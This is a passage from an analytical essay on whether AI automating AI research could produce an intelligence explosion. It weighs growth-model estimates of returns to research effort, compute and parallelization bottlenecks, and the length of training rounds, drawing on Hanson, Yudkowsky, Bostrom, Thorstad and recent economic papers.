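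In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue that we should expect such failures even from the most capable systems. They call human intelligence "familiar" because we know roughly which abilities go together. AI, they argue, is likely to be "strange", combining superhuman and subhuman abilities in ways that no person does. They conclude that a system can make a silly mistake and still have general intelligence. They also reject high IQ scores as proof of general intelligence in AI, because the link between IQ tests and other abilities has been found only in humans.

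They also doubt that general intelligence is a single thing even in people. For example, human vision takes extremely complex processing, but there is no obvious reason to group it with skill at word puzzles. They see general intelligence as the ability to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments, which they think can't be reduced to a single number without making arbitrary choices.

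This is a good argument against treating intelligence as a single quantity, but a weaker one against the possibility of a general way to improve it. The Transformer improved both translation and coding, whether or not the two gains can be measured on a common scale. The argument is also a reason for caution about the benchmark studies, because researchers mostly test what language models can attempt and what developers care about. The correlations may be weaker among tasks that nobody has thought to test.

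AI models' strengths are as striking as their weaknesses. Patel reports that an AI solved a Millennium Prize problem in 2026, the same year that Morris and colleagues described frontier models failing at simple tasks. This is probably partly because computers can check proofs, so developers can give a model endless practice with reliable marking. General training makes a model fairly good at most tasks, and this kind of practice then makes it much better at some of them.

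Much of AI research also has results that a computer can check, such as whether code runs or whether a new training method lowers the loss, so models may become very good at it too. The gaps would still hinder an explosion if they included a skill that research requires. One such skill may be judging which research proposals are worth pursuing, and AI systems are still poor at that.

### How much of Hanson's premise survives

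Hanson may well be right that a broadly capable system contains thousands of specialised parts, but he was wrong to infer that a project must improve them separately. A better architecture, more compute and more text have each raised scores on most benchmarks at once, so a few general changes can improve many skills. Systems still need specialised practice, though, and developers' spending suggests that they need a lot of it. To start a local explosion, a project would still have to find either a general improvement that its rivals lacked or a much cheaper way to supply this practice.

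Hanson was right that one reasonable architecture is rarely much better than another. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that only one architectural change between 2012 and 2023, the Transformer, made an enormous difference. We can't tell from one case whether another such change will come soon, or at all. But AI systems could test far more designs than people have, and if a comparable improvement exists, a company that already has the compute to use it at full scale could get most of the benefit without waiting years.

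## Whether better AI speeds up AI research enough to sustain itself

The self-improvement loop gives a developer more research labour. The developer can run more copies of a more efficient system on the same computers, and a more capable system works faster or has better ideas. But researchers tend to find the easiest improvements first, so each round is harder than the last. The loop sustains itself only if the labour grows fast enough to offset the increasing difficulty.

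The supply of labour could be large. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough compute to generate about 10¹³ tokens a day. On one set of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, a researcher's working day. Dividing the first number by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million if the token figure for a day's work is off by a factor of ten either way, whereas frontier developers employ thousands. The estimate assumes AI systems that are as good as expert researchers and need about as much compute to run as today's systems. If they needed a hundred times as much, 20 million would become 200,000.

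### Early versions of the argument

In 2013 Yudkowsky called the crucial quantity the return on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much extra thinking a mind gets by using its thinking to improve itself. He illustrated it with the first nuclear reactor, which physicists built in Chicago in 1942. In a reactor, k is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces by splitting atoms. The reaction grows if k is above 1 and dies away if k is below 1. In Chicago k reached 1.0006, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. The doubling was this slow only because 0.6% of the neutrons were released late. If the neutrons released immediately had been enough to bring k to 1.0006, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second. So the speed of a chain reaction depends on how long each round of splitting takes as well as on k.

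Yudkowsky called a k below 1 for AI an "intelligence fizzle". For example, if w units of mental work improve a mind by only log(w) units, 100 units of work bring an improvement of 4.61. Reinvesting that improvement raises the total to 4.65, and further rounds add almost nothing. A k slightly above 1 produces an "intelligence combustion", in which AIs gradually speed up the whole economy but no single AI contributes much. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson, who had not confirmed it. An "intelligence explosion" requires k well above 1 for improvements that an AI can make quickly without waiting for new chip factories, such as rewriting its own software. Yudkowsky did not try to calculate k for AI, because he thought nobody understood thinking well enough.

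Bostrom's formula, in which the rate of improvement equals optimization power divided by recalcitrance, does not specify this number either. Suppose a system's optimization power is proportional to its intelligence, I. If recalcitrance stays constant, dI/dt = cI, and intelligence grows exponentially, possibly at a modest rate. To get an explosion, Bostrom assumed that recalcitrance falls as 1/I, so that dI/dt = cI². Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, points out that this is a strong assumption. Under it, intelligence in Bostrom's example grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

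Bostrom based the assumption on Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. He asked readers to imagine that AI had been doubling in capacity every 18 months, roughly in line with Moore's law plus better software, while the effort to improve it stayed about the same. Thorstad replies that chipmakers had to increase their effort enormously to sustain Moore's law. The growth models economists now use allow for this increase.

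### The standard growth model

These models build on work on innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Chan and colleagues write the central equation as

dA/dt = A^(1−β) · E^λ

Here A is software quality and E is effective research labour, the number of human and AI researchers, adjusted for how good they are. The exponent λ (lambda) describes how well researchers work in parallel. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. If λ is 0.5, they make only about 1.4 times as much, because they duplicate each other's work or wait for each other's results. The exponent β (beta) describes how much harder new ideas get to find as software improves. If β is 0, the same researchers can keep improving software by the same percentage each year. If β is 1, they can add only the same absolute amount each year, which is a shrinking percentage.

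Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of software quality:

growth rate = E^λ / A^β

With a fixed number of researchers, growth slows as A rises. To keep it steady, E^λ has to rise as fast as A^β. If g_E and g_A are the growth rates of effort and software quality, this means λ·g_E = β·g_A, so

r = λ/β = g_A / g_E

The returns to research effort, r, are the number of times software quality doubles in the long run each time research effort doubles.

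Once AI systems do all the research, effort depends on software quality. If E = kA for some constant k, the growth rate becomes k^λ · A^(λ−β). This rises with A if λ is greater than β, which is the same as saying that r is above 1. If r is exactly 1, progress continues at the same pace, and if it is lower, progress fades. (Ord uses the letter r for 1 + λ − β, which passes 1 at the same point.)

The step E = kA is exactly right if A measures how little compute a developer needs to run a system of a given ability, because halving the compute per copy lets the same chips run twice as many copies. But the published estimates of r measure how efficiently developers train systems, and better training produces more capable researchers rather than more of them. Chan and colleagues have to assume that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to these gains, an assumption they call potentially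 questionable. They might also be underestimating the effect, since even a huge number of mediocre researchers may not be able to do the work of one genius.

Ord notes that the version about running costs describes a labour explosion, not an intelligence explosion, because the AI researchers increase in number but not in intelligence. He treats it as something of a lower bound, since a developer could also use the labour to make its systems more intelligent.

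### Ten times the pace in about 17 months

Chan and colleagues use the model to estimate how quickly progress might accelerate. They take λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, the averages of estimates for three areas of AI research. Each doubling of software quality then multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so the next doubling takes about 76% as long. They set the first doubling at 4.5 months, which is how long software improvements alone have recently taken to double training efficiency. The table below shows how the doublings add up.

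| Doublings so far | Length of the latest doubling (months) | Total time (months) | Pace compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.3 times |
| 3 | 2.6 | 10.5 | 2.3 times |
| 5 | 1.5 | 14.0 | 3.9 times |
| 7 | 0.9 | 16.0 | 6.6 times |
| 9 | 0.5 | 17.2 | 11.4 times |

The pace of progress only slightly more than doubles in the first ten months, and it passes ten times its original level within about 17 months. This would easily count as an intelligence explosion, but it is slower than the one Hanson argued against, which took only weeks.

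The end of the curve is much steeper. If each doubling keeps taking 76% as long as the last, infinitely many more doublings fit into the seven weeks after the ninth. So the equation does include a few weeks as explosive as anything Hanson had in mind, but only after 17 months of accelerating progress. The equation is also least reliable in those weeks. Even the ninth doubling would take only about two weeks, whereas large training runs now take months. Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field believes progress would actually become infinite, and people who use such models generally expect them to stop matching reality before that point.

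The timing also depends on λ and β separately, not just on their ratio, r. A λ of 1.40 is hard to believe, because it means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, which leaves no room for them to get in each other's way. Halving both λ and β leaves r unchanged at about 1.39 but reduces the gap between them from 0.39 to 0.195. Each doubling then takes 87% as long as the last, and progress reaches the tenfold pace after about 32 months.

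Whether progress becomes infinite also depends on the form of the equation. When growth depends on a power of A, any lasting acceleration leads to infinity at a definite date. Ord shows that progress can accelerate without reaching infinity in finite time under other equations, such as dA/dt = kA·log(A), in which each doubling adds a fixed amount to the growth rate instead of multiplying it. If each doubling adds 31% of the original pace, progress takes about three years and 29 doublings to become ten times as fast. The two equations give nearly the same results over the first few doublings, so it would be hard to tell them apart from early data.

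However, Chan and colleagues start from today's pace, and full automation could raise that pace at once by adding a huge number of researchers. Their 17 months would shrink to ten weeks if the first doubling took about 18 days, about seven times as fast as now. Suppose a developer's research workforce becomes a thousand times as large and λ is only 0.5, so that progress starts about 32 times as fast as before. If β is 0.6, r is 0.83 and progress gradually slows, but the first ten doublings still take only about two months, compared with nearly four years at today's pace. An r below 1 therefore doesn't rule out an intelligence explosion, though it does mean that the explosion fades.

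In practice, AI systems are taking over research gradually, which would spread some of this jump over the years before full automation. A workforce a thousand times larger would also need compute for its experiments, and might get far less than it needs.

### Estimates of the returns to research effort

Since r equals g_A divided by g_E, researchers can estimate it by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, did this for several areas of machine learning and computer science, measuring effort by the number of human researchers. They found that software had probably improved faster than effort had grown, which puts r above 1. They concluded that the first AI systems able to do all AI research might produce dramatically better ones within months, even with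 fixed compute. They expected limits on experiments and training time to slow this but thought there were plausible ways around both.

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) measured effort by the number of published papers. Their central estimates of r were between 1.2 and 1.9. The highest was for language models, with a 90% interval of 1.07 to 3.21. The interval was 0.73 to 2.09 for computer vision and 0.38 to 2.71 for reinforcement learning. The intervals are wide partly because Ho and Whitfill had only an average rate of improvement in software quality, not yearly data, and had to assume that the rate was constant.

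Counting papers also misses some of the effort. For example, a count of language papers leaves out the computer vision research that contributed much to the Transformer's "residual connections", shortcuts that carry information past parts of a network. The omission biases r only if the missing effort grew at a different rate from the counted effort. Ho and Whitfill think academic research probably grew more slowly than research at AI companies, so including it would raise r for measures based on company data. Most estimates also leave out improvements made after pretraining, and including those could raise r further.

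Other problems could make the true value lower. Chan and colleagues point out that compute grew rapidly during the years the estimates cover. Some of the progress credited to researchers may therefore have come from greater compute, or have been possible only because of it. For example, the Transformer's advantage over older designs grew with scale. If compute stopped growing, the same researchers might achieve less.

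Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by OpenAI's compute spending and staff from 2022 to 2025, instead of by counting papers. Each year, compute spending grew about 3.7-fold and staff about 2.3-fold, while training efficiency across the field grew about threefold. They gave compute two thirds of the weight and staff the rest, because compute took about two thirds of the money. This puts r at about 0.96, which is only just below 1, but it shows that another reasonable measure of effort can easily move the estimate to the other side of 1.

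All these figures assume that AI researchers can replace every input, including compute. One simple adjustment for fixed compute divides each estimate by three, which brings them all below 1. It is unclear whether so large a cut is justified. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) fitted two models to data from four companies and got opposite answers about whether labour can replace compute.

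The equation may also fail at the speed of an intelligence explosion. Economists developed it for economies in which the number of researchers grows by a few percent a year, whereas an explosion might multiply research labour many times over within months. It also puts no limit on how much work people can do at the same time, so an infinite number of researchers could make infinite progress in five minutes. Real researchers would still have to wait for their experiments to finish. Ho and Whitfill conclude that better statistics on past progress will not help much more. They would prefer experiments, such as giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and measuring how much they discover.

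### The case that ideas run out

Critics of the intelligence explosion point out that research has become harder in one field after another. Thorstad compares it to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the easy fish go first. In the 1950s a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs, but by the 2000s it led to less than one. Rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60% between 1971 and 1991, while growth in crop yields fell by 15%. Machines could remember more than people and specialise less, but Thorstad argues that the problems themselves are hard, so replacing human researchers with machines doesn't remove the difficulty.

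His main example is computer chips. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues calculated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that keeping Moore's law going took about 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971.

But these figures imply a high r. The number of transistors on a chip doubled every two years, or about 21 times in 43 years. Research effort rose eighteenfold, which is slightly more than four doublings, so r is about 5. If the number of chip researchers had risen in proportion to the number of transistors, progress would have accelerated sharply. Bloom and colleagues counted spending on equipment as well as people, so r for labour alone would be lower. Still, falling research productivity shows only that β is above zero, which every model here already assumes, and not that r is below 1.

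Thorstad has a better argument against very long explosions. Even mildly diminishing returns add up over many rounds, and past growth can be a poor guide to how long growth will last. A well-known 1960 model predicted that world population would become infinite by 2026. Population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, but forecasters now expect it to level off at around 11 billion. Chan and colleagues agree that r must eventually fall below 1 as AI nears physical and computational limits, but say that nobody knows how far away those limits are.

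Thorstad rejects the hypothesis that self-improving machines will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He concedes that diminishing returns may not be a severe problem for research that goes only a little beyond what we know. Chan and colleagues calculate that reaching ten times today's pace takes about 8.5 doublings, or a roughly 360-fold improvement, in software. That is more than a little beyond what we know, but much less than the hypothesis Thorstad rejects may require.

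Thorstad also questions how much intelligence improves when its inputs improve. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of underground oil reservoirs, exponentially more compute brought only linear gains in performance. The best chips had about 33 million times as many transistors in 2022 as in 1972, but few people would say computers had become 33 million times as intelligent. Part of this evidence depends on how performance is measured, since a linear gain in a chess rating is an exponential gain in the odds of winning. His objection affects the published estimates of r, which assume that each gain in training efficiency produces an equal gain in research labour. It doesn't affect the version of the model in which better software reduces the compute each AI researcher needs, because twice as many copies supply twice as much labour however intelligent they are.

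Thorstad makes a related point against the philosopher David Chalmers, who argued that any increase in intelligence brings at least a proportional increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers's example was Alan Turing, who was only somewhat more able than the average person but designed a computer, while the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that Turing worked when the easy discoveries had not yet been made. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but unable to design computers.

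The essay *Lossy self-improvement* raises the more practical objection that friction will weaken the loop. As a company assigns more AI agents to a problem, they duplicate more of each other's work, which means a low λ in the growth model. The essay also cites the "complexity brake" of Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, who argued that each advance in understanding intelligence makes the next one harder, which means a high β. Both effects are plausible, but the essay doesn't estimate how large either one is.

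### How strong the loop is now

The estimates of r describe a future in which AI does all the research. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask how strong the loop is already. They look for a "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI alone is enough to speed up progress in AI even if the number of people and the amount of compute stop growing. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

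return to research × research effort gained from capability × capability gained from software > 1

Each is an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing that follows from a 1% change in another. The return to research is the r of the growth model. Cunningham and colleagues set it at 1 because software efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which each doubling of software efficiency adds about 4.5 points. To keep progress going at the same rate, those 4.5 points must roughly double research effort, so each point must raise it by about 15%. Cunningham and colleagues estimate from AI engineers' reports of their own productivity that the gain has been around 9% per point since coding agents appeared, which is about 60% of what the loop needs.

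The result depends heavily on how fast software has been improving. Cunningham and colleagues list other estimates, ranging from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year. The table changes only this rate, keeping their 9% and threefold growth in effort.

| Yearly improvement in software efficiency | Return to research | Strength of the loop (1 is self-sustaining) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times (small training runs) | 0.37 | 0.22 |
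| 2.5 times (the largest training runs) | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| 3 times (the value they use) | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 10 times (all stages of development) | 2.10 | 1.26 |

With the highest estimate, the loop is already strong enough to sustain itself. This isn't very likely, partly because research effort may be growing faster than threefold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run internal coding systems had grown 100-fold in six months. If that makes total research effort grow much faster, the return to research is lower than the table shows. Cunningham and colleagues left this compute out because they don't know how much companies spend on it, and they think it is probably still a small part of the total.

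The futurist and science-fiction writer Ramez Naam is much more sceptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026), he calculates that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times as strong to sustain itself, compared with about 1.7 times on Cunningham and colleagues' figures. He still expects extremely fast progress by the standards of almost any other technology.

Slow software progress alone is unlikely to explain this gap. With the other values unchanged, Naam's result would require software efficiency to improve by a factor of only 1.2 to 1.4 a year, below every estimate in the table. So the disagreement is probably mostly about how much AI helps research. With everything else unchanged, Naam's range implies that each point on the Epoch index raises research productivity by only 1.5% to 3%, instead of 9%. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, that would make research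 1.2 to 1.5 times as productive after a year, compared with about 3.3 times at 9% per point.

Naam supports a low figure by arguing that real AI research is harder than benchmarks suggest, that sharply diminishing returns lie behind AI's most impressive numbers, and that developers need exponentially more resources to maintain the pace of progress. The 9% also comes from engineers' reports, which may overestimate how much AI helps them. Even if the reports are accurate, the gain applies only to labour, which is one part of research effort. If labour makes up a third of that effort, as its share of OpenAI's spending suggests, a 9% gain in labour productivity raises total effort by about 3%. The loop would then need to be five times as strong to sustain itself, which is the lower end of Naam's range.

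Much therefore depends on whether speeding up engineers speeds up research proportionally. This seems doubtful while experiments take up so much of the budget, so 60% is probably too high for now. But Cunningham and colleagues see ample evidence that the gain per point has risen recently, and it should keep rising as AI systems take over more of the work. In a note for METR, two of them call their figures a very loose first draft and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Naam also concedes he could be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress.

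AI could also speed up its own progress through the economy. More capable systems earn more money, which pays for more compute. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds this effect and allows advances in one area of research to help others. In one simulation, AI does all software research but only 5% of the work in other sectors, and growth becomes infinite within six years. This loop could work even if r for software alone were below 1. But it would be slower, since it depends on investment and new factories, and much of it would take place in the wider economy instead of one company.

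Even a self-sustaining acceleration might not raise average task ability much, because it needs only skill at AI research. Cunningham and colleagues point out that AI systems could get better and faster at improving AI software while making much slower progress at jobs where good training data are scarce. They think progress might also accelerate in other work that is easy to check, such as mathematics. A company in this position could have the best AI researchers in the world and still be far from having overwhelming power.

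## How steady progress across tasks could end in a jump or a bottleneck

The returns to research effort describe what happens once AI systems do all of AI research. Until then, people do part of the work, and the speed of research depends largely on how long that part takes. A steady rise in the share of automated work can therefore end with research suddenly speeding up. But a few tasks that are hard to automate can also hold research back for years after machines have surpassed people at nearly everything else.

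### The last human tasks

Suppose a research project takes people 100 days. If AI does half of the work in no time, people still need 50 days for the other half, so research goes twice as fast. In general, if AI does a fraction f of the work in no time and the rest runs at human speed,

speed-up = 1 / (1 − f)

Computer engineers use the same formula, Amdahl's law, for programs that can only partly run in parallel. The table shows what happens if AI takes over another ten percentage points of the work every year.

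| Year | Share of the work AI does | Research speed (human speed = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1.1 |
| 3 | 30% | 1.4 |
| 5 | 50% | 2 |
| 7 | 70% | 3.3 |
| 8 | 80% | 5 |
| 9 | 90% | 10 |
| 9.9 | 99% | 100 |

Research speed only doubles in the first five years. In the tenth year, it rises from 10 times human speed to 100 times with five weeks left, and by the end of the year people no longer limit it. Yet AI takes over the same amount of work every year, so someone who tracked only the share of automated work would see a straight line. Hanson could therefore be right that machines will take over one kind of mental work after another at an even pace, and research could still speed up suddenly at the end.

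A jump depends on AI taking over the last tasks as quickly as the first. If AI instead takes over half of the remaining human work each year, its share goes from 50% to 75% to 87.5%, and research speed doubles every year without a jump. If humans still have to do the last 5% for twenty years, research runs at most 20 times human speed during that period, however good machines get at the other 95%. The sceptic's argument for a bottleneck therefore uses the same formula as the argument for a jump.

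The automated work also takes some time. If AI does 99% of the work but only ten times as fast as people, the 100 days shrink to 1 day of human work and 9.9 days of AI work. Research then goes about 9 times as fast, not 100. Waiting also limits the speedup, since an experiment that has to run for ten days takes ten days whether a person or a machine runs it.

The same arithmetic applies to compute. Cunningham and colleagues suppose that AI helps improve only one of two processes that a system needs. If both use the same amount of compute, making one ten times as efficient makes the whole system only 1.8 times as efficient. Even if that process needed no compute at all, the system would be only twice as efficient. Progress would speed up for a while and then stall, which they call a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most where checking an answer takes few resources, as in making a trained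 model run faster, and less with new architectures, where checking takes many. This would seriously limit progress if most of the gains come from rare changes of architecture like the Transformer.

### How far one input can replace another

The formula assumes that research needs every task in a fixed proportion. In practice a laboratory can often do more of what has become cheap and less of what is still expensive. If coding costs nothing but expert judgement is scarce, researchers can try all ten proposals instead of asking an expert to choose one. Economists measure this flexibility with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which is the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. A bicycle maker needs two wheels per frame whatever wheels cost, so σ is 0. If chips become 1% cheaper relative to researchers and a company then uses 2% more chips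 per researcher, σ is 2.

A standard formula combines compute, K, and labour, L, into research effort. With equal weights it is

effort = (½K^((σ−1)/σ) + ½L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

The next table keeps compute at 1 and increases labour from 1.

| σ | Effort with 100 times the labour | With a million times | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 7.5 | 88 | 512 |
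| 1 | 10 | 1,000 | no limit |
| 2 | 30 | 250,000 | no limit |

If σ is below 1, the fixed input always limits how fast research can go. But that limit can be very high if σ is close to 1, so research could still become hundreds of times faster even if it can't accelerate forever.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, applies the idea to the separate tasks of AI research. The usual growth model assumes that enough mediocre researchers can do the work of a brilliant one. Tadepalli's model instead allows for tasks that AI can't do at all. A company can move all its people to those tasks, but even with unlimited AI labour it can speed up research by at most

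(1 / (1 − f))^(1/(1−σ))

If σ is 0, this is the same as the formula for the last human tasks. Tadepalli's central value for σ is 0.61, which raises the limit from 2 to about 6 when AI does half the work, and from 10 to about 370 when it does 90%.

An explosion in this model requires two things. AI must keep taking over human tasks, to raise the limit. It must also do the automated tasks with less and less compute, because otherwise the company only spreads the same chips over more tasks. Tadepalli calculates a return for each requirement, and both returns have to be above 1, as with r.

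The return for taking over tasks is 3.45. Tadepalli gets this figure from METR's time horizons by assuming that research tasks vary in length as METR's test tasks do. Under that assumption, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human work. The return would still be about 1.35 if σ were 0. The return for efficiency is only 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. When Tadepalli varied all the inputs within their plausible ranges, both returns were above 1 in 49% of cases, and efficiency had the lower return in 80%. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an explosion.

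The figure for taking over tasks is probably too optimistic. The model behind it bases the difficulty of automating a task only on the task's length, but deciding which problem to work on might take a good researcher an hour and still be among the last tasks to be automated. The model also leaves out the compute that experiments need.

### Compute for experiments

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how well labour can replace that compute. They collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, with estimates of staff, wages, chip rental prices and compute. A company that wants a given amount of research for the least money will shift towards whichever of labour or compute gets cheaper, so they could estimate σ from the size of that shift.

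The simpler model measures research compute by the number of calculations. Calculations became much cheaper relative to wages over the decade, and companies bought so many more that compute took up a growing share of their spending. Companies behave this way when compute can easily replace labor, and the estimated elasticity of substitution between the two (σ) is 2.58.

The alternative model counts how many experiments a company can afford at close to the size of its largest training runs, because small experiments may reveal too little about large networks. Training runs grew faster than calculations got cheaper, so each experiment became more expensive relative to wages. Yet companies spent a growing share of their money on compute, which suggests that they couldn't do without the experiments. The estimate of σ is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically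 indistinguishable from 0, the bicycle maker's value.

The same shift in spending supports opposite conclusions because the price of a calculation fell while the price of a large experiment rose. If σ is above 1, software can accelerate without limit on fixed compute whenever r is above 1. If σ is exactly 1, r is multiplied by labour's share of research effort, so a share of one third divides r by three. If σ is below 1, endless acceleration requires new ideas to get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, since it would mean that a fixed number of human researchers could cause an explosion by themselves.

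Neither estimate is reliable. When Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of compute differently as a check, the higher estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the critical value of 1. The lower estimate has a deeper problem, because it relies on a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024. Whitfill and Wu applied that ratio to every company in every year. The alternative model therefore assumes that the number of large experiments a company could afford never changed, and they acknowledge that this could make its estimate badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues instead cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. The two sources may define research differently, but such a large gap makes the assumption of a constant ratio hard to trust.

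A more efficient training method does not remove the bottleneck in the alternative model, because it reduces the compute needed for experiments and for the largest runs in the same proportion. Learning more from small experiments would help. If researchers could predict how a large network behaves from one a thousandth the size, they could run a thousand times as many useful experiments with the same compute. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small scales, and that AI systems might find better ways to do it. The Transformer is a mixed precedent, because small experiments correctly showed that it was better than older designs but greatly understated the improvement.

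A σ near 0 seems too pessimistic, since researchers learn from small experiments, and 2.58 seems too optimistic, since some of what they learn turns out wrong at full scale. If the true value is somewhat below 1, fixed compute would eventually stop the acceleration, but research might first become many times faster.

### Working in parallel

Even if compute were plentiful, a company might not be able to use millions of AI researchers at once. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, the economist Phil Trammell (2026) gives the example of trying to double a robot factory's productivity. No number of engineers can do this in ten minutes, because they have to make a change, test it and learn from the result before they know what to change next. AI research has the same problem, since many experiments depend on the results of earlier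 ones.

Trammell therefore adds another quantity to the growth model, the technology for dividing research among many workers and combining their results. Software that coordinates teams of AI agents is an example. How much research gets done then depends on whichever is scarcer, researchers or the ability to use them at the same time. There are three possible outcomes, even if r is above 1:

- If this ability improves at least as fast as the research workforce grows, progress accelerates as the usual model predicts.
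- If it improves more slowly than the workforce but faster than the technology itself, there is still an explosion, but a slower one.
- If it only keeps up enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it rise indefinitely.

Trammell thinks that a shortage of researchers, rather than a lack of ways to coordinate them, has usually slowed technological progress. If so, we can learn little from past data about what happens when researchers become abundant. AI systems should be easier to coordinate than people, because a new copy can start with everything the others know and read their experiment logs at once. But copies also share the same biases, and Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

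Trammell still expects automation to bring a technological explosion. The size of the obstacle is unknown, but researchers could measure it by giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem and the same amount of time, then recording the group size at which extra agents stop helping.

### Software and hardware together

The obstacles described so far apply if compute is fixed, but AI could also help design and make better chips. Davidson and colleagues model this as a network in which progress in one field makes research in another more productive. Better chips allow more software experiments, and better software helps engineers design chips.

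Two fields can accelerate together even if neither could alone. Suppose a 1% improvement in either software or chips raises yearly progress by 0.7% in its own field and 0.4% in the other (both figures are invented). If only software improves by 1%, its yearly progress rises by less than 1%, so its percentage growth rate falls. If both improve by 1%, yearly progress in each rises by 1.1%, so both growth rates rise.

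Davidson and colleagues find that this result still holds with hard-to-automate tasks if AI takes over such tasks fast enough. The remaining human work then limits research less and less. But new chips often have to wait for factories, so the hardware feedback loop could relieve a shortage of compute only if the acceleration lasts several years rather than months.

A loop through hardware would also be harder for one project to keep to itself, because chipmakers sell to many AI companies. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes the related point that if several research groups share their improvements, the whole field can become self-amplifying even when no single group is. An explosion that started this way would not be local.

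### The length of each round

An improved AI system can help with further improvements only after someone has built it, but growth models usually treat improvement as continuous, as if every small gain immediately helped with the next. Ord calls the length of one round of improvement the "generation time" and shows that it determines whether ability can become infinite by a definite date.

Suppose first that every round takes one year, and that each system improves on its predecessor by the square of the predecessor's ability:

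Aₙ₊₁ = Aₙ + Aₙ²

If the first system has an ability of 2, the next five have abilities of 6, 42, 1,806, about 3 million and about 10 trillion. This is much faster than exponential growth, but ability stays finite because only five rounds fit into five years. In the continuous version, dA/dt = A², ability reaches infinity after half a year, before the first round would have ended.

Now suppose the generation time falls but never below one week. At most 53 rounds can then finish in any year, so ability stays finite however large the improvements are. Any minimum generation time has the same effect.

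The generation time therefore has to shrink towards zero fast enough for infinitely many rounds to fit into a finite time. If the first round takes a year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year and so on, a million rounds take about 14 years and infinitely many take forever. If each round instead takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many rounds fit into two years. Ability then becomes infinite even if each round adds only one point. The shrinking of the rounds produces the infinite growth, as long as the improvements keep adding up without limit.

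The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff gave an example in 1985. Suppose computers double in speed every two years, and AI systems running on these computers take over the research that makes this happen. After the first doubling the AI researchers work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The total is

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

and at the end of the fourth year computers would be infinitely fast. Now add the condition that no doubling can take less than three months. Computers become 16 times as fast in the first three years and nine months, exactly as before. From then on they double every three months, so after five years they are 512 times as fast as at the start. They get 16 times faster every year from then on, which is extremely fast but no longer accelerating.

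Ord expects an intelligence explosion to go through similar phases. Growth would accelerate while AI shortens the rounds, continue at a fast exponential rate once the rounds can't get much shorter, and level off near some limit on ability.

### Training runs and faster loops

Large training runs now take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. Progress could still be very fast, because a single run could bring a large improvement. At ten times the recent pace, training efficiency would double about every two weeks instead of every 4.5 months. The table shows how much each run would have to contribute.

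| Length of one round | Improvement needed per round for ten times the recent pace |
|---|---|
| 3 months | about 100 times |
| 1 month | 4.7 times |
| 2 weeks | 2 times |
| 1 day | 5% |

A hundredfold improvement in one round would be hard to achieve. Researchers could keep working during a training run and collect thousands of small improvements for the next system. But the AI systems doing this research would not get much smarter until the run ended, so the feedback loop would help little before then.

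One way round this is to shorten the runs. Eth and Davidson argue that more efficient training methods could make both training runs and experiments progressively faster. A method that is four times as efficient could produce an equally good system in about three weeks instead of three months. The company could instead train for the full three months and get a better system, but it can't use the same gain for both. The more it uses efficiency gains to shorten runs, the less it can use them to improve the system's ability, which the loop also needs.

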